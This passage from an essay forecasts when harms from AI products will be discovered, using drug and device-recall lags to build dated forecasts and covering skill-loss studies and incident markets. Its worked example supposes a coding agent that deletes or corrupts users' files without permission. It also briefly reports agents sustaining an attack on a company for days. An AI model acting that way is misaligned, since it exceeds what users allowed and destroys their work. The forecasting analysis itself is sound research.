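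### Whether AI is a normal technology

These objections are part of a wider dispute about whether any earlier technology is a good guide to AI. In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. They argue that its effects on society will take decades, because companies have to turn new models into products and organizations then have to change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factories first had to redesign their layouts. Similarly, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

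*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious harms, including job losses and mass surveillance, but think existing institutions can deal with them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) still held that human and organizational change limits AI's effects more than the technology does. It called resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense.

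Critics reply that past cases leave out what is new about AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that superintelligent AI could bring changes too large to compare with past cases. The journalist Derek Thompson, who asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), takes a middle position. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts that the economic effects look normal so far but thinks the risks do not, because models develop dangerous abilities that even their makers did not expect. Mythos Preview's unplanned hacking ability supports him on that point.

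The two sides disagree less about present-day AI than their slogans suggest. In November 2025, some of the leading advocates of each view published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that such systems would not be normal if they arrived within a decade. They mainly disagree about whether that will happen. The AI 2027 side gave median dates from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that building such systems will require slow learning from the real world.

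Part of that statement is now outdated. It described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that can't work autonomously for long periods. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on another company for about two and a half days. This suggests that the abnormal risks may begin before strong AGI does, though it doesn't show that strong AGI has arrived.

The "normal" view is stronger for harms that depend on many people or organizations adopting AI. These include malfunctions in hospitals, biased hiring and lost jobs, where existing regulators, courts and professional bodies can respond much as they do to other products. Past cases are also useful for the psychological effects of chatbots. Chatbots spread much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption suggests, but researchers can still study their users' health with familiar methods.

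The view that no past case fits is stronger for catastrophes caused by highly autonomous systems, especially ones still inside a company. Even the Knight essay says there is "no useful reference class" for estimating the probability of AI risks, so the leading advocates of the normal view don't offer a base rate for these risks either. The ten-year median for drug withdrawals is not evidence that there are ten years to prepare.

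Past cases fit AI-enabled cyberattacks only partly. Decades of software flaws show how attackers and defenders respond to new tools, but most of that record comes from a time when people searched for the flaws themselves. It is a better guide to which systems will stay unpatched than to how soon someone will find the flaws.

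## Making a dated forecast for frontier AI products

The simplest way to forecast when people will discover a product's harm is to take its release date and add a median lag from medicine. The table does this for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and for a model released on 9 November 2026. It uses the median lags for the drugs studied by Downing and colleagues and the AI-enabled devices studied by Ren and colleagues.

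| Past cases | Product | A quarter found by | Half found by | Three-quarters found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, first safety event | ChatGPT | May 2025 | February 2027 | November 2028 |
| AI-enabled devices, recall | ChatGPT | August 2023 | March 2024 | November 2025 |
| AI-enabled devices, recall | Model released in November 2026 | July 2027 | February 2028 | November 2029 |

These dates apply only if a harm exists and somebody finds it. Just 32% of the drugs and 4.8% of the devices had an event during the studies. The two medians for ChatGPT are almost three years apart, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of past cases. By February 2028, the company may have replaced the newer model.

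### The procedure

1. Name the hazard and the event that will count as discovery. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. That didn't count, because the models were already out.
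2. Choose past cases that came to light in the way this hazard probably will.
3. Start from the whole distribution of their lags, including the slow quarter.
4. Split the typical lag into exposure (waiting for enough use), latency, recognition and action. Medical studies rarely report this split, so the forecaster usually has to assume it.
5. Adjust each part separately. A chatbot's fast growth shortens the wait for exposure, but it doesn't make a regulator decide any faster.
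6. Allow for harms that don't exist or that nobody will ever find.
7. Publish a range, along with the evidence that would change it.

It also helps to record when the harm itself began, if anyone knows. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, uses the date of the first actual harm, such as the first wrongful denial or crash. It doesn't count a product launch, a lawsuit or a flaw that nobody exploited. If a source reports a harm "since at least November 2019", that month is only the latest possible start.

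Step 6 extends the earlier formula for a product with a clean record. Let *q* be the chance that the harm exists and somebody will eventually find it, and let *F*(*t*) be the share of such harms found by age *t*. For a new product, the chance of discovery by age *t* is *q* × *F*(*t*). For a product that has reached age *s* without a discovery, it is:

*q* × [*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)] ÷ [1 − *q* × *F*(*s*)]

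The three forecasts below assume that lags follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow discoveries. All the multipliers and values of *q* are also assumptions. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the forecast.

### An agent that destroys files

Suppose a company released a new model for coding agents on 9 November 2026. The hazard is that the agent deletes or corrupts users' files without permission. The discovery event is a public statement in which the company confirms the fault and announces a fix, a restriction or a withdrawal. The announcement is a better event to forecast than the completed repair, because a repair can take years. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of 182 recalls of AI-enabled devices were still unresolved when their study ended.

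Those devices are the closest past cases, and their median time to recall was 458 days. In the table, half of that time is assumed to be exposure, a quarter recognition and a quarter action.

| Part | Days in the device record (assumed split) | Multiplier (assumed) | Days for the agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 229 | 0.1 | 23 | AI products gain users much faster |
| Latency | 0 | None | 0 | The damage is immediate |
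| Recognition | 114.5 | 0.5 | 57 | Users notice missing files, but the company has to trace the cause |
| Action | 114.5 | 0.2 | 23 | The company can change the model remotely |
| Total | 458 | | 103 | |

If the fault exists and the company will eventually confirm it, the median date is 20 February 2027. Scaling the quartiles of the device record in the same way puts the middle half of the forecast between 7 January and 13 July 2027. This seems reasonable, since easily visible AI faults led to action in three days to seven months.

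*q* is much harder to set. Companies recalled only 2.1% of software-only AI devices, but a coding agent can take many more kinds of action than those narrow tools can. If *q* is 50%, the chance of an announcement by 9 May 2027, six months after release, is 35%.

| Assumption | Value used | Lower value | Chance by May 2027 | Higher value | Chance by May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure multiplier | 0.1 | 0.05 | 37% | 0.5 | 24% |
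| Recognition multiplier | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40% | 1 | 27% |
| Action multiplier | 0.2 | 0.1 | 37% | 1 | 24% |
| *q* | 50% | 25% | 18% | 75% | 53% |

The result depends most on *q*, which has the least evidence behind it. Counting how many earlier coding models had such a fault would therefore improve this forecast more than further work on the multipliers.

A small change in the hazard can matter even more. Suppose the agent leaves the files in place but writes wrong numbers into them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classed 19 of 36 public AI failures (53%) as silent. The mean time to detect a failure ranged from minutes or hours for broken infrastructure to months for the slowest class. If recognition takes five times as long as in the device record instead of half as long, the chance of an announcement within six months falls to 6%, and the median moves to July 2028, when the company will probably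 have already replaced the model.

Several independent complaints about the same fault should raise the forecast sharply. Ren and colleagues modeled a typical device that combined hardware with software and had no clinical study. They estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if nobody had reported a problem, and a 49% chance (95% interval 10% to 98%) if a European safety notice had recorded a problem with how people used it. Some of those notices may have been part of the recall itself, so early warnings probably predict recalls less well than these figures suggest.

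### A small rise in depression

The second hazard is a 10% rise in new diagnoses of depression among people who use a general chatbot for at least an hour a day. The discovery event is a warning that cites a measured increase and comes from a national health authority in the US, the UK or an EU country. The hazard is probably common to general chatbots, so the time to discovery starts at ChatGPT's release. No authority seems to have issued such a warning by early December 2026.

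The forecast event has to involve a rate, because a count of cases can rise while the product gets safer. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated that incidents were increasing but use was growing much faster, so harm per use was falling.

Rofecoxib is the closest single case, but one drug doesn't give a distribution of discovery times. The forecast therefore starts from Downing's median of 4.2 years, with rofecoxib as a check.

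| Part | Years in the drug record (assumed split) | Multiplier (assumed) | Years for chatbots | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Chatbots gain users faster, though only heavy users count |
| Latency | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | The harm may take months of use to build up |
| Recognition | 1.2 | 4 | 4.8 | Depression is common, and nobody routinely links chats to health records |
| Action | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | Health authorities have no obvious reason to act faster |
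| Total | 4.2 | | 7.1 | |

A lag of 7.1 years is longer than the five years rofecoxib took to leave the market, which makes sense because rofecoxib had large controlled trials. This lag would put the median date for a warning in January 2030, but four years have already passed without one, which rules out the earliest dates. If a warning ever comes, the median date is now March 2031, with a 50% chance that it comes between November 2028 and February 2035.

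Suppose there is a 30% chance that the harm is real and, if it is, a 60% chance that an authority ever warns about it. Then *q* is 18%, and the chance of a warning by the end of 2030 is 7%.

| Assumption | Value used | Range tried | Chance by end of 2030 | Median date if a warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure multiplier | 0.2 | 0.05 to 1 | 7% at either end | January 2031 to February 2032 |
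| Latency multiplier | 2 | 1 to 6 | 8% to 6% | November 2030 to October 2032 |
| Recognition multiplier | 4 | 1 to 8 | 6% to 4% | Late 2028 to April 2035 |
| Action multiplier | 1 | 0.5 to 3 | 8% to 6% | November 2030 to October 2032 |
| *q* | 18% | 5% to 40% | 2% to 17% | March 2031 |

The forecast date is most sensitive to the recognition multiplier, but the chance of a warning depends most on *q*. Setting the multiplier to 1 brings the date forward by more than two years but slightly lowers the chance of a warning by 2030. If authorities recognized harms that quickly, they would probably have found a real one already, so four years without a warning would be stronger evidence that there is no harm.

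The number of users hardly matters here. Assume that 2% of heavy users would have a new diagnosis of depression each year without the chatbot. By the earlier formula for a small rise in a common harm, detecting a 10% increase takes:

6.18 × 0.02 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 31,000 person-years

A study that also had to measure the background rate would need about 62,000 person-years in each group. With 100,000 heavy users and 100,000 other people, that would take about seven months. If the background rate were 0.5% instead of 2%, it would take about two and a half years. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, so there should be plenty of heavy users to study. The difficulty is getting linked records and ruling out the possibility that people who are becoming depressed use chatbots more.

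If a company agrees to link accounts with health records, the forecast time to discovery should therefore be considerably shorter. If a large, long trial randomly limits some people's use and finds no difference between the groups, the 30% chance that the harm is real should be lowered.

### What studies of skill loss have found

Research on AI and human skill has grown quickly, but *The Cognitive Divergence* reported in March 2026 that nobody had tracked the attention or writing ability of the same people through several years of AI use. Existing studies mostly measure things like how well people perform just after losing access to AI, or how much they learn while using it, rather than the loss of skills they already had.

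In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group solved 74%. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. When the team repeated the experiment with a separate test beforehand, the gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so the results may reflect a temporary drop in effort more than lasting harm to ability.

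Students seem to learn less when AI does the work for them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of data from an online mathematics platform to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't easily paste. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, their odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a question that 60% of students used to get right, that is a drop to about 53% (confidence interval 46% to just under 60%). In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI.

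Other studies have similar findings. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI.

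But AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes let a random subset of 211 undergraduates use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. The students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on an unaided test right afterward and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Because the time was fixed, the experiment didn't test what happens when students use AI to finish sooner.

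The best-known evidence on whether AI erodes skills people already had comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In examinations without AI, they found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and detection of more advanced growths did not fall significantly.

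A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, though the confidence interval doesn't rule out a true fall to about 23%. Even this fairly small study took 4.6 years, from the start of the trial in November 2021 to the publication of its results in June 2026.

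*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills. Since the suspicion is already widespread, a forecast should be about when researchers will confirm it.

### A slow loss of programming skill

The third hazard is that experienced programmers who hand most of their coding to AI get at least 10% worse at programming without it. The discovery event is the publication of two studies by independent teams, each of which follows programmers for at least two years and finds that heavy AI users lost at least 10% more of their unaided performance than light users did. This event marks when the harm is recognized, so the forecast includes no time for official action.

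Slow harms such as leaded gasoline don't provide a usable distribution, so this forecast adds up estimates for each part.

For latency, *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted rates of skill loss to studies in four fields. The rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.7% a month, with 1% for people who relied on satellite navigation. At 1% a month, losing a tenth of a skill takes about 10.5 months. It takes about two months at the highest rate and 4.4 years at the lowest.

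| Part | Starting value (years) | Multiplier (assumed) | Result (years) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2.5 (assumed) | 1 | 2.5 | Many programmers began delegating most of their coding around mid-2025 |
| Latency | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | A 10% loss at 1% a month |
| Recognition | 4.6 | 1.5 | 6.9 | The length of the Norwegian trial, plus time for a second team |
| Total | | | 10.3 | |

A delay of 10.3 years from ChatGPT's release ends in March 2033. Adding up typical values slightly understates the total, because long delays exceed the typical value by more than short ones fall below it. An 80% range is 6.5 to 16.3 years, or mid-2029 to early 2039. Its width is about the same as the gap between the totals from all the low assumptions below and all the high ones.

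We assume a 60% chance that the loss is real and, if it is, a 70% chance that two teams ever confirm it. They might not, because programmers who rarely use AI may become too hard to find. That makes *q* 42%, and the chance of discovery by the end of 2035 is 31%.

| Assumption | Value used | Range tried | Chance by end of 2035 | Median date if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2.5 years | 1.5 to 4 | 35% to 26% | March 2032 to September 2034 |
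| Latency | 0.9 years | 0.2 to 4.4 | 34% to 19% | July 2032 to September 2036 |
| Recognition multiplier | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 38% to 23% | November 2030 to July 2035 |
| *q* | 42% | 15% to 70% | 11% to 52% | March 2033 |

If a suitable study of programmers is already under way, the recognition estimate is too long. Evidence that programmers regain their skill after a few days of practice should lower *q*, because the loss would matter less and fewer teams would spend years studying it.

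### Published forecasts of AI incidents

Most existing forecasts are about disasters, which are easy to notice. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) put it at 70%. The general public's figure was 35%. If such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

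In an October 2025 snapshot, Manifold's prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* was much higher, at 45% by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030. Its damage threshold was a hundred times lower, which makes the gap less surprising. Prices in markets with few traders can also be inconsistent. *Probability of AI caused disaster* found that Manifold traders gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000.

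Good Judgment's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) is a better model for a checkable forecast. Forecasters estimated how many AI incidents and hazards in health care the OECD would record from February through May 2026. The question specified the web page, the settings and the closing date, and included the totals for the same months in 2024 (59) and 2025 (103). At one point, forecasters put a 72.5% chance on a total between 105 and 134.

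Such totals are easy to score but are a weak measure of how dangerous AI is. Globaia, citing the Stanford AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out that such counts also rise when people use AI more or report more of its failures.

None of these forecasts covers depression or lost skills. They also can't be used to check the file-deletion forecast, because a fault could destroy thousands of people's work without causing a billion dollars in damage.

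### Common errors

Forecasters often count the same delay twice. The drug median already includes the time lost because doctors report few side effects, so a forecaster who multiplies recognition time by seven because most cases go unreported adds that delay again. The multiplier should cover only the difference between drugs and chatbots, so the depression forecast uses four.

People also misread a median as a deadline. Only about 16% of the drugs in Downing's study had had a safety event by the age ChatGPT will reach in February 2027, so the lack of an official warning by then would not contradict the drug record.

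Forecasters can also fool themselves by later changing what counts as the predicted event. Someone who predicted that a health authority would issue a warning by 2030 may be tempted to count a lawsuit or a worrying news story instead.

Long calculations can also make a guess look more certain than it is. The depression forecast is a 7% chance by the end of 2030, but varying *q* alone within a reasonable range moves it between 2% and 17%. It should be published as "probably under 20%", with 7% as the best single estimate.

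### Scoring the forecast later

A forecast needs fixed dates on which someone can mark it right or wrong. The base assumptions give these:

| Forecast | First check | Second check | Third check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company confirms that the agent destroyed files | 23% by 9 February 2027 | 35% by 9 May 2027 | 44% by 9 November 2027, if the model is still in use |
| Health authority warns about depression | 4% by end of 2028 | 7% by end of 2030 | 12% by end of 2035 |
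| Two studies confirm loss of programming skill | 3% by end of 2028 | 10% by end of 2030 | 31% by end of 2035 |

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the company confirms the fault by 9 May 2027, the 35% forecast scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42. If it doesn't, the score is 0.35² = 0.12. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

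A single result is weak evidence of whether a 35% forecast was good, because an event with that chance could easily happen or not. If 20 unrelated forecasts of 35% are well calibrated, about seven of the events should occur. Publishing many forecasts about different faults and products is therefore better than refining one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reviewed predictions collected in a survey a year earlier, is a precedent for scoring AI forecasts in public.

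The forecaster should name a judge in advance and save copies of the evidence, since companies edit their web pages. Every forecast that has reached its date should be scored, including those where nothing happened. Checking only the harms discovered so far would bring back the problem of right truncation. If someone did this in 2030, any loss of programming skill confirmed by then would have come years before the 2033 median, so the forecast would seem too slow even if it was exactly right.
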